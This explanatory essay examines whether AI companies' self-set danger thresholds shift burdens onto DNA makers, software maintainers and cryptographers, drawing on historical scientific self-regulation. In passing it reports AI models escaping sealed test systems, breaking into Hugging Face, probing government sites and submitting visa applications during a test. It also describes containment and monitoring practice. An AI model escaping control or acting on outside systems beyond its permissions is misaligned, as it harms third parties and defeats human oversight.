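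OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sealed systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff's ordinary work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's training, filters and monitoring |
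| Public release | Customers' work | The model's training, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

Staff can now stop the output of every research job within 35 seconds of an order, and the company uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the sealed systems. These rules apply to training and to models that customers will never use.

Internal use is the weakest stage. OpenAI isolates models during research because, it says, it cannot yet rely on their training alone to prevent harm. When staff start using a model for ordinary work, the company ends that isolation and relies more on the training, along with prior tests and monitoring of everything the model does. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The company's researchers also gain most from having the model at this stage, so an outsider checking for lenient rules should look there first.

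### The case that companies restrain themselves, and the critics

The pauses are good evidence that AI companies restrict themselves as well as other people. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work and later said that this had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a joint pause with rivals.

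But the companies adopted the strictest of these rules only after their models had escaped. OpenAI lost some time to its two pauses but still put Astra on sale between them. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also linked the second pause to reports of agents behaving unexpectedly on government websites, so the company was already under outside pressure.

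Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had worked on the models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

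Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because his job was to describe the company's safety work to the public. But people who resign are not a fair sample of the staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger and Coxon both take the danger seriously, and seem to disagree more about how well the companies are handling it. Outsiders can hardly judge that without seeing how managers respond when a safety rule delays a model.

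Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on 8 October. If safety-minded staff follow his advice, the companies will lose a source of respectability and some skilled labour, but also the people most likely to argue for a stricter danger line. If MacKenzie's certainty trough exists in these companies too, these departures could leave more confident people in charge of the thresholds.

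### Did the old rules shift a burden?

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules". The five conditions give different results for OpenAI's rules before the break-in and its rules since November.

| Condition | Before July 2026 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The community wrote the line | Met | Met |
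| It spared its own comparable work | Met: unreleased models faced lighter rules | Not met for training; unknown for internal use |
| A neighbour bore a real cost | Met for Hugging Face, though the amount is unclear | Unknown |
| The neighbour had little say | Met | Met: OpenAI still decides |
| Neither risk nor prevention cost explains the line | Unknown | Unknown |

The break-in at Hugging Face was a harm, but repairing the damage and guarding against another attack are burdens. Hugging Face counts as a neighbour because it handles the same kind of models, though one company's repairs are weak evidence about a whole field.

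The effort needed to prevent harm does not justify the old rules, because OpenAI could seal its own computers, while Hugging Face would have had to defend itself against an experiment it did not know about. Whether the level of risk justified them is less clear. Before July, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that a model in a sealed system was safer than one on sale to the public, and that lighter rules were therefore enough. That defence depends on whether the company had reason to trust the seal. METR did not investigate earlier incidents during training because they were outside its scope. If those incidents had already shown that models could get out, the old rules would come closer to a burden shift than any of the AI thresholds that legislators wrote.

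## The work that falls to biologists and software defenders

Hugging Face had to clean up after one accident, but other fields have to take precautions that may never end, because AI models could help someone misuse synthetic DNA or find flaws in software that almost everyone uses. AI safety proposals often rely on DNA manufacturers to check the orders they receive and on programmers to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

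### Checking DNA orders

A biologist who wanted to study a virus's genes once needed a sample of the virus. Today the biologist can send a file containing a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Someone planning a biological weapon could try the same thing, so many companies screen orders before shipping them:

1. Software compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", such as genes from dangerous viruses.
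2. If the software finds a match, a trained member of staff examines it, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
3. The company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA.
4. It then ships the order or refuses it, and may report the customer to the authorities.
5. It keeps a record so that investigators can trace the DNA later.

Some laboratories own machines that make DNA on the bench, so the manufacturers of those machines have to build in a similar check.

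Biologists asked for screening of DNA orders long before AI companies did. At a conference in Berkeley in 2006, synthetic biologists, who design and build genetic systems, discussed a declaration that supported shared screening software and encouraged researchers to buy only from companies that screened. More than 30 campaign groups objected to scientists regulating themselves. DNA makers formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, and that November the US health department (HHS) proposed its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009).

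In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins revived the idea by voluntarily committing to buy DNA only from companies that screen for dangerous orders. Two prominent protein designers, David Baker and George Church, went further and proposed making screening mandatory and storing all synthesised sequences in secure databases, according to *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov.

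The promise required little of the protein designers, since many of the largest DNA makers already screened, and it left the designers' own software unrestricted. There is a good reason for what looks like a burden shift. A protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which usually requires ordering the DNA.

AI companies joined in later. OpenAI called for stronger screening in June 2025, when it expected its models to become more capable in biology. A year later, researchers, technologists and former officials wrote to Congress asking it to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The biotechnology magazine GEN, which reproduced the letter in *Open Letter* (2026), counted the chief executives of the major AI laboratories among those who agreed. The signers called the evidence about AI's present effect on biological risk "genuinely mixed" and said the case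 for screening did not depend on any view of AI.

If screening was worth doing anyway, AI companies are not responsible for its whole cost, but AI has added to the work. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that protein-design models could redesign toxins so that existing screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught most, but not all, of the redesigned sequences.

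### The rules and the cost to DNA makers

The main American rule applies to scientists with federal life-science funding, who may buy DNA only from companies that follow the screening requirements in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework resulted from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, these companies must check customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and protect their data. The July 2026 policy on dangerous research separately controls which experiments those scientists may do.

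The framework's future is less clear. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework. A stricter standard had been due in October 2026, as the DNA maker Eurofins Genomics warned its customers in *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*.

The larger gap is that someone spending private money can buy from a company that does not screen. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the White House to ask Congress to close this gap, in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require DNA sellers across the EU to screen. The European Parliament and member governments would have to approve it.

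DNA makers pay for databases, customer checks, record storage and staff to examine flagged orders. They may also lose customers who dislike the delay from screening. Non-profit groups such as SecureDNA and IBBIS offer free screening software, so donors already cover part of the cost. Staff time is harder to reduce, and it takes up a larger share of a company's income as DNA gets cheaper.

Voluntary screening is unfair to careful companies because rivals that skip the checks can charge less. A rule for everyone would remove that advantage and let companies pass the cost on to their customers. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, predicted that companies already meeting American standards would gain from such a rule. That may be true of large firms, but small ones have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of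 trained staff.

### Keeping dangerous data out of models

Screening can stop someone from obtaining dangerous DNA. Some have also proposed stopping AI models from learning to design it. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, voluntarily left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. Because Evo 2 is open-weight, other people can train it further on the missing data.

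In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into levels by how much it would help a model design a dangerous pathogen. Most data would remain open, and only vetted users could access the most worrying kinds.

A developer loses fairly little by leaving out data its customers do not need, though a model trained without data on human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines. Access controls would place a heavier burden on virologists and the curators of public databases, who would have to classify their results and vet the people who ask for them. They would also lose some of the freedom to publish that American scientists won in 1985.

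Restricting data that thousands of people have already downloaded would achieve little. The proposal makes more sense for new experiments, especially those that measure which genetic changes make a virus spread, because the virologist who produces the results may be the only person who can prevent their release. Whether the gain in safety is worth the lost research depends on how much such data improves a model, which is unknown.

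### A flood of accurate reports

Software maintainers, who look after programs that others depend on, have more direct experience of the burdens AI creates. Some of the best records come from curl, a free program for moving data over the internet that has many billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has written often about its security work.

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week, and its team of seven took between a few hours and several days to assess each one, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). AI at first made this work harder by producing plausible but false reports, such as one about a crash in a function that did not exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told a technical meeting that the project stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026.

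Those invented reports had practically disappeared by spring, but accurate ones replaced them. Over one weekend in October and the days that followed, curl received about ten new reports a day, Stenberg wrote in the newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. That peak was about 20 times the rate of a year earlier. Accurate reports also take longer to handle, because the team has to investigate real bugs but can quickly dismiss invented ones. Earlier that month, the project had a record 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release.

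In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argued that ignoring these reports, as critics of AI often tell the maintainers to do, would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. Open-source projects usually have no legal duty to fix anything, but curl has a reputation to protect, and some of its developers sell support to companies that expect secure releases. If curl refuses to list a genuine flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, someone else can appeal and have it listed.

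On 26 October the curl project began handling all but the most serious security flaws in public, so that more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the key maintainers as overloaded and conceded that the change would give attackers slightly more time to exploit each flaw. The change therefore shifts some of the maintainers' burden onto users as a small extra risk. That risk may grow, because the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, as reported in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). If he is right, secrecy will also protect a project less than it used to, because even a hint may be enough for an attacker.

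Besides curl, Stenberg listed more than 25 affected projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. A Linux Foundation survey found that large projects had the most trouble and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their main concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

AI has also helped maintainers. It finds flaws that already existed, and fixing them makes software safer. In 2026 curl will include code from more authors than in any previous year, which Stenberg attributes partly to AI giving newcomers help and confidence. But someone also has to review their work, so curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

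### What AI companies offer defenders

AI companies have started scanning important open-source projects free of charge. One of curl's maintainers signed the project up for Anthropic's scheme, and on 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
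| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The fix suggested in the last report would have replaced correct code with code that created the flaw the report described. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Many included suggested repairs, but the maintainers usually had to work out the fix themselves, and two weeks later they had not dealt with 11 of the bugs. Stenberg was glad of the help but thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. When Anthropic sent 25 more reports in early December, the team postponed them until after its next release.

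GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking themselves. In a pilot for six projects, they reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to the maintainers. The title of Wolf and Cochran's account of the pilot, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), is a fair summary of the maintainers' complaint.

AI cannot yet be left to write the fixes either. Security researcher Keith Hoodlet co-authored a study of AI-generated patches and discussed it in an interview titled *Half of the AI patches don't work* (Bressers, 2026).

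Some companies also offer early access and money. Under Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, Anthropic let selected defenders use a powerful model before releasing it widely. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can pay for finding more flaws, but AI has already made that cheap. Maintainers have a greater need for people to fix the flaws, and the donations can pay for that work.

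Stenberg quoted an example from the firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of one company's software cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost about $128,000 in wages, about 400 times as much as the scan, before anyone fixed anything. Contrast sells security products and so has a reason to stress the problem, but reviewing the findings would still cost far more than the scan if each took only five minutes.

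### AI-assisted attacks

For most of 2026, the extra work came from people reporting flaws rather than from attackers exploiting them. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

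Three weeks later the centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with freely available hacking tools that security testers had built to find weaknesses. They worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their activity was easy to detect. The centre judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

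That judgement puts much of the responsibility on organisations that neglected the basics. In its annual review, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. But good practice is also becoming more demanding. On 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC advised organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and install fixes within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). A large bank can probably do this, but a school or small charity with no security staff may not be able to, even if its precautions would have been adequate a year ago.

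### Cryptographers review an AI's discovery

Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but governments are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. Two of the main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers a set of AI-generated results about lattices. The most important was a quantum attack on the structured type of lattice that both standards use. The cryptographers published their review two weeks later, on the same day as the results, in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The group had formed amid online rumours that AI had broken encryption.

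The group found that the attack affects how security grows with size. The attack's cost grows roughly as *n*<sup>log *n*</sup>, where *n* is the size of each structured component. This is far slower than exponential growth such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Ignoring all constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises *n*<sup>log *n*</sup> from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>81</sup>, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> rises from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>512</sup>.

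The real standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. At that size the constants are so large that the reviewers estimated the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations against even the smallest versions, making it much worse than known attacks. They expected other researchers to improve the attack soon, but advised organisations to keep adopting the standards.

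The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the standards, reached the same conclusion on 3 December. It remained confident in the standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster (NIST, 2026). In October it had published a timetable that allowed older methods until 2035.

This was a good way to consult a neighbouring field. The cryptographers saw the results before the public did, had two weeks to check them and used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost. They welcomed the research and asked AI companies for more, including details of which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. They also wanted more investment in testing encryption, and additional standards based on different mathematics.

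A second set of discoveries went less smoothly. On 2 December, American officials announced that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some encryption now in use. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice results and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government about what to disclose and did not identify the affected systems. Both companies plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027.

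In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) feared that the lack of information would push organisations into a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. He understood that the experts who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret, and he wanted independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak. Secrecy may be justified until a fix is in place, but the people who must replace the encryption cannot judge how urgent the work is and had no say in what to tell the public.

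### The argument for societal adaptation

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues gave the case for preparing other fields a name in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dangerous AI capabilities spread, because training gets cheaper and other developers catch up.
2. Safeguards at the first company to develop a capability can therefore delay its misuse but not prevent it.
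3. People outside AI can use the delay to make misuse less harmful.
4. Only they can take some of the necessary precautions.

If all four are true, those people should start preparing before the capability is widespread.

The spread of capabilities is easiest to see in computer security, where the NCSC found attackers using cheap open models. Anthropic and OpenAI made the same point about encryption when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". The evidence is weaker in biology, since knowing how to make a pathogen does not give someone the skill or equipment to do it. AI companies also influence how quickly capabilities spread by deciding when to release a model, whether to publish its weights and how well to guard it against theft and copying, so they should not treat that speed as beyond their control.

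The second premise can support restraint as well as adaptation. A year's delay helps a lot if maintainers spend it fixing flaws, so a company that expects others to prepare has a good reason to give them time, though how much they can achieve in that time is uncertain. The NCSC's finding that most attacks were preventable supports the third premise, but curl's backlog shows that more warnings do not help people already working as fast as they can.

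The fourth premise seems right. An AI company cannot inspect an order sent to a DNA maker, decide which code goes into curl or replace a hospital's encryption. But the argument shows who should do the work and leaves open who should pay for it.

### Should the people who create the risk pay?

The usual reply is that those who create a risk should pay for the precautions. This seems fair when one company profits from a model and volunteers deal with the consequences. It would also improve the company's decisions, because a developer that does not pay for other people's precautions, like the injurer in Schäfer and Schönenberger's example, may release a model that does society more harm than good.

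Deciding who created the risk is difficult. Programmers wrote the flaws that AI models find, many businesses use open-source software without paying for its upkeep, and criminals choose to attack. Organisations would have had to replace their encryption by 2035 even without AI. A fair charge would cover only the extra cost that AI creates, such as replacing encryption several years early, and nobody has measured that cost reliably.

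Charging AI companies for every flaw they report could also do harm, because they could save money by not reporting them. A contribution based on their revenue, or on the capabilities of the models they sell, would avoid that incentive.

The cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, differs from one task to another.

| Task | Who can probably do it most cheaply | Who mainly pays now |
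|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders | DNA makers | DNA makers, their customers and donors |
| Update screening for AI-designed sequences | DNA makers and AI developers together | Unclear |
| Check whether an AI-found flaw is real | Whoever ran the scan, at least for a first check | Maintainers |
| Approve and release the fix | Maintainers | Maintainers |
| Replace vulnerable encryption | The owners of each system | The owners of each system |

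DNA makers are in the best position to screen orders because they see both the sequence and the customer. A chatbot's filter cannot stop someone who learned from a textbook or used another model. But the two precautions can work together, so AI companies are still responsible for controlling their models.

DNA makers could still be owed payment, as the Arizona cattle feedlot was when the court closed it and made the developer pay. If the law makes every company screen, customers will pay most of the ordinary cost through higher prices, which seems reasonable because they benefit from the DNA. But AI developers cause much of the cost of keeping up with AI-designed sequences, and they could pay for it directly by funding the free screening software.

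Screening does not qualify as a burden shift from AI companies to biologists. Biologists proposed it almost two decades before AI companies took it up, DNA makers helped write the rules, and the cost of prevention explains why the work falls to them. Supporters of the 2026 letter wanted a single national standard for everyone.

The case is stronger for the first check on AI-found flaws. Whoever runs a scan can test the results before sending them, and GitHub and Microsoft showed that this can remove most of the work. Maintainers know their own code better and will sometimes need to make the final decision, but that is no reason for them to also sort through thousands of unchecked findings. Stenberg asked only for a person to explain each problem briefly before attaching the full report, and for more people to help assess and repair the flaws.

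Even so, nobody has shown that the danger thresholds AI companies set caused this burden. Most reports to curl come from independent researchers using tools anyone can obtain, and curl volunteered for Anthropic's scans. An AI company would come closer to shifting a burden if it released a model knowing it would find flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, and counted those fixes as one of its safeguards without giving maintainers the time or money to make them.

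## What the pattern predicts for AI companies' self-governance

The table applies the five conditions for a burden shift to fifteen episodes. A dash means that the condition can't be judged for that episode, usually because no neighbouring field was involved.

| Episode | Community wrote the line | Spared its own comparable work | Neighbour bore a real cost | Neighbour had little say | Neither risk nor prevention cost explains it |
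|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers withheld, 1940 | Met | Not met | Not met | — | Not met |
| Release of atomic bomb data, 1945–46 | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Recombinant DNA rankings, 1974–76 | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Bacterial testing left to infection specialists | Met | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Not met |
| Biotechnology companies left to cities | Met | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Unknown |
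| Collider safety reviews, 1999–2008 | Met | — | Not met | — | Not met |
| H5N1 pause, 2012 | Met | Unknown | Not met | — | Unknown |
| Funding pause reaches coronaviruses, 2014 | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Tuberculosis projects suspended, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Asilomar AI principles, 2017 | Met | Unknown | Not met | Met | Unknown |
| European, Californian and New York thresholds | Not met | Not met | Not met | — | Unknown |
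| OpenAI's rules before July 2026 | Met | Met | Met | Met | Unknown |
| OpenAI's rules since November 2026 | Met | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| DNA screening | Not met | Unknown | Met | Not met | Not met |
| First check on AI-found software flaws | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Met |

No episode meets all five conditions. OpenAI's rules before the Hugging Face break-in come closest, and newer evidence bears on the condition that remains unknown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings were about how well OpenAI had sealed its test systems, the company had little reason to trust the seal, and its lighter rules for unreleased models would be hard to justify. Otherwise,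 the condition stays unknown.

### A small and selected sample

The table cannot show that burden shifts are rare. Even if all fifteen episodes had been picked at random and had clearly failed the test, a true rate of burden shifts as high as 18 per cent would produce that result one time in twenty. The episodes are also not independent, since three concern recombinant DNA and two concern OpenAI. If they amount to only four independent cases, one for each field, the corresponding rate is 53 per cent.

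The episodes are also not a random sample. Historians write about scientists who raised an alarm in public, while a field that quietly wrote itself a lenient rule may have left no record, so the older cases probably make scientists look more restrained than they usually are. Several of the AI cases have the opposite bias, because they attracted attention when something went wrong. Another investigator could also reasonably change some of the entries, especially those on comparable risk.

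### Six predictions

A full burden shift may be uncommon, but parts of the pattern recur, and Gieryn's theory of boundary-work gives a reason to expect them. If AI companies define what counts as dangerous in a way that protects their own work, six things should follow.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger lines sit just beyond current work | New thresholds that no existing model reaches | A new threshold that stops work already under way |
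| 2. Lines move when the work reaches them | A company loosens a rule shortly before a model would trigger it, with no new evidence about risk | The model triggers the rule and the company applies it as written |
| 3. Authors exempt their own research as safety work | Lighter containment for safety experiments than for equally risky ones | The same containment for both |
| 4. Testing goes to other fields without funds | Outsiders do necessary checks at their own expense | Developers pay for the checks |
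| 5. Restrictions reach rivals and outsiders first | Binding rules for small, foreign or open-weight developers before the largest companies | Binding rules for the largest companies first |
| 6. After a visible incident, governments impose a broader line | Binding rules that cover more than the companies' own definitions | Governments leave the companies to write the rules |

As of late 2026, the second prediction has the most support. OpenAI dropped its promise not to release models above medium risk, and Anthropic relaxed a security standard eight days before it released the first model protected under that standard. When Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, the company applied the rating instead of redefining it, but by then the rating no longer prevented a release.

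The record on the first prediction is mixed. The 2023 pause letter and the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations both exempted everything that companies had already built. Contrary to the prediction, OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and the rules that followed it affected research already in progress. But an accident had forced the company to act, so the next limit it sets without one would be a better test.

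The third prediction looked stronger before July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents with reduced safeguards in systems that turned out to leak. Afterwards the company required safety experiments to meet the same security rules as other research. It moved these experiments to approved systems first, which gave them priority but did not exempt them from the rules.

Evidence on who pays for testing is incomplete. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI without pay, although they accepted free use of its models, and curl's volunteers check AI-found flaws. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would also evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. If taxpayers fund those tests, the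 companies save money without shifting the cost to a neighbouring field.

The fifth prediction is mostly wrong about binding rules. California, New York and the EU put the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models, and the two states exempted smaller companies from most of their laws' requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open models, but those warnings are not binding. A law that limited open-weight releases and left closed models alone would support the prediction, unless lawmakers could show that the difference in risk justified it.

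The White House has so far done the opposite of what the sixth prediction requires. After models escaped from tests at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, those three companies and three others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Basu described the accord as making self-regulation the official response to the failures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it created no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump thought AI companies should police themselves.

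Another incident did lead to a somewhat broader demand. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and that this prompted the first action of the administration's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Reporting an incident is a far smaller burden than giving up an experiment. Still, it is early to abandon the prediction, because the broad American policy on dangerous pathogens came more than 14 years after the ferret experiments. Even in that case, the claim that narrow lines lead to broad ones was hard to prove.

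### Three rival explanations

Researchers could produce several of the same results because they know their own work well, not because they are protecting it. Those who have watched a model for months have grounds to trust it and to worry about its successor, so they would draw the line between the two. They would also worry more about rivals whose work they cannot inspect. But if knowledge moves the line, new evidence should lead companies to tighten rules as readily as they loosen them, and OpenAI did tighten its rules after the break-in. The reported warnings fit this explanation less well, because they suggest that some staff were worried while executives were not. They fit better with MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the managers one step removed from the work are the most confident.

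Commercial competition could also lead companies to relax their limits when their work reaches them, since a company that stops alone may lose customers to one that continues. Competition explains particularly well why OpenAI allowed itself to release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. If competition is the main cause, companies should accept much stricter rules if their rivals must obey them too. Altman's suggestion of a joint pause and Anthropic's proposal for a government veto both suggest that they would. Competition would not explain why a company fought a rule that bound every rival equally.

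If companies regulate themselves because they fear legislation, their rules should be strict when a law seems close and looser when the threat recedes. Nash compared environmental codes across American trade associations and found that the codes appeared in industries that citizens and governments thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. The accord fits that pattern, since it followed months of bad news about AI. But Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, so federal legislation was not an obvious threat. If the companies now do more than the accord requires, fear of federal legislation will be a poor explanation, though they may still be concerned about laws in the states and Europe.

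### What the chemical industry's rules achieved

Economists have studied the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme for more than two decades. The industry's main trade association started it in 1989, when the public thought badly of chemical companies, and required members to follow codes on pollution, safety and other matters. In its early years the programme had no outside certification or explicit penalties, so it was much like the safety policies AI companies have written for themselves.

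King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members cut their pollution more slowly than the rest of the industry. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, 2002).

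A simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead, because the companies with the worst records may have the most to gain from joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, allowed for this by using factors that influence whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. In a draft of the study, several calculations showed that members' plants raised their air pollution, adjusted for toxicity, by 7 to 9 per cent relative to comparable plants. That increase was larger than the average yearly fall of 6 per cent across all plants.

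The results on accidents were better. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme improved members' safety, measured by work accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The results may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from air pollution falls on other people. If the same is true of AI, voluntary rules should do more to stop models from damaging their developers' own computers than to reduce the work passed on to software maintainers.

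The trade association later replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced outside audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo these audits and that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. These are the industry's own figures and include no comparison with non-members, so they cannot show whether the audits helped.

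### How AI companies differ from the earlier cases

Four differences affect how far the older evidence applies to AI:

- **Money.** In 1975 most molecular biologists depended on government grants. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising at least $30 billion, as Basu recounted. Biologists had already seen the problem on a smaller scale. When veterans of Asilomar and others met in 2000 to consider its legacy, they concluded that commercial conflicts of interest had undermined scientific self-governance, according to Blue and Hogan. Money does not always win, since Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares until it could "make confident safety decisions".
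- **Secrecy.** Recombinant DNA researchers published their methods and let journalists into their meeting. AI companies keep their most capable models and many of their test results private, so an outsider often cannot check whether two experiments are equally risky.
- **Few firms.** Responsible Care had to discipline a large and varied membership, while the accord has six signatories. A small group can agree faster and notice more easily when a member breaks its word. It can also agree on a line that suits all of its members. Companies outside the group, which include Microsoft and Amazon, have promised nothing under the accord.
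- **Products in use.** No one was selling products made with recombinant DNA when Berg called for a moratorium. AI companies have customers who would notice if a service stopped, which makes a full halt more expensive. But public use also produces evidence of harm that the biologists of 1975 did not have.

Because of the differences in money and secrecy, AI companies are more likely than the scientists at Asilomar to set limits that protect themselves. The small number of companies could help or hurt self-governance, depending on whether anyone outside the group has a say in the rules.

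### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Seats for affected fields.** Outsiders with some power over the rules have improved them. Cambridge's review board is one example, and research on human subjects is a larger one. After a 1974 American law, local boards had to review federally funded experiments on people, and at least one member of each board had to represent non-scientific concerns. Aidinoff and Kaiser admit that the boards can be frustratingly bureaucratic, but point out that they did not stop research.

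A seat on a purely advisory body is worth much less than one with a vote. The chemical industry's trade association had a Public Advisory Panel, which it eventually abolished. A member who served on the panel for seven years recalled in *Environmental Ethics* that the industry's self-regulation had done the public some good, but not nearly enough. For AI, this suggests giving software maintainers or biologists a vote on rules that would create work for them, or at least a right to a public answer.

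Having outsiders write the definitions deals directly with the authorship condition, but outsiders can write bad ones too. Congress made whole categories of nuclear information secret in 1946, and the 2026 policy on dangerous research requires declarations from scientists who study crop diseases. Outsiders did better in Cambridge, where the review board heard both sides before deciding.

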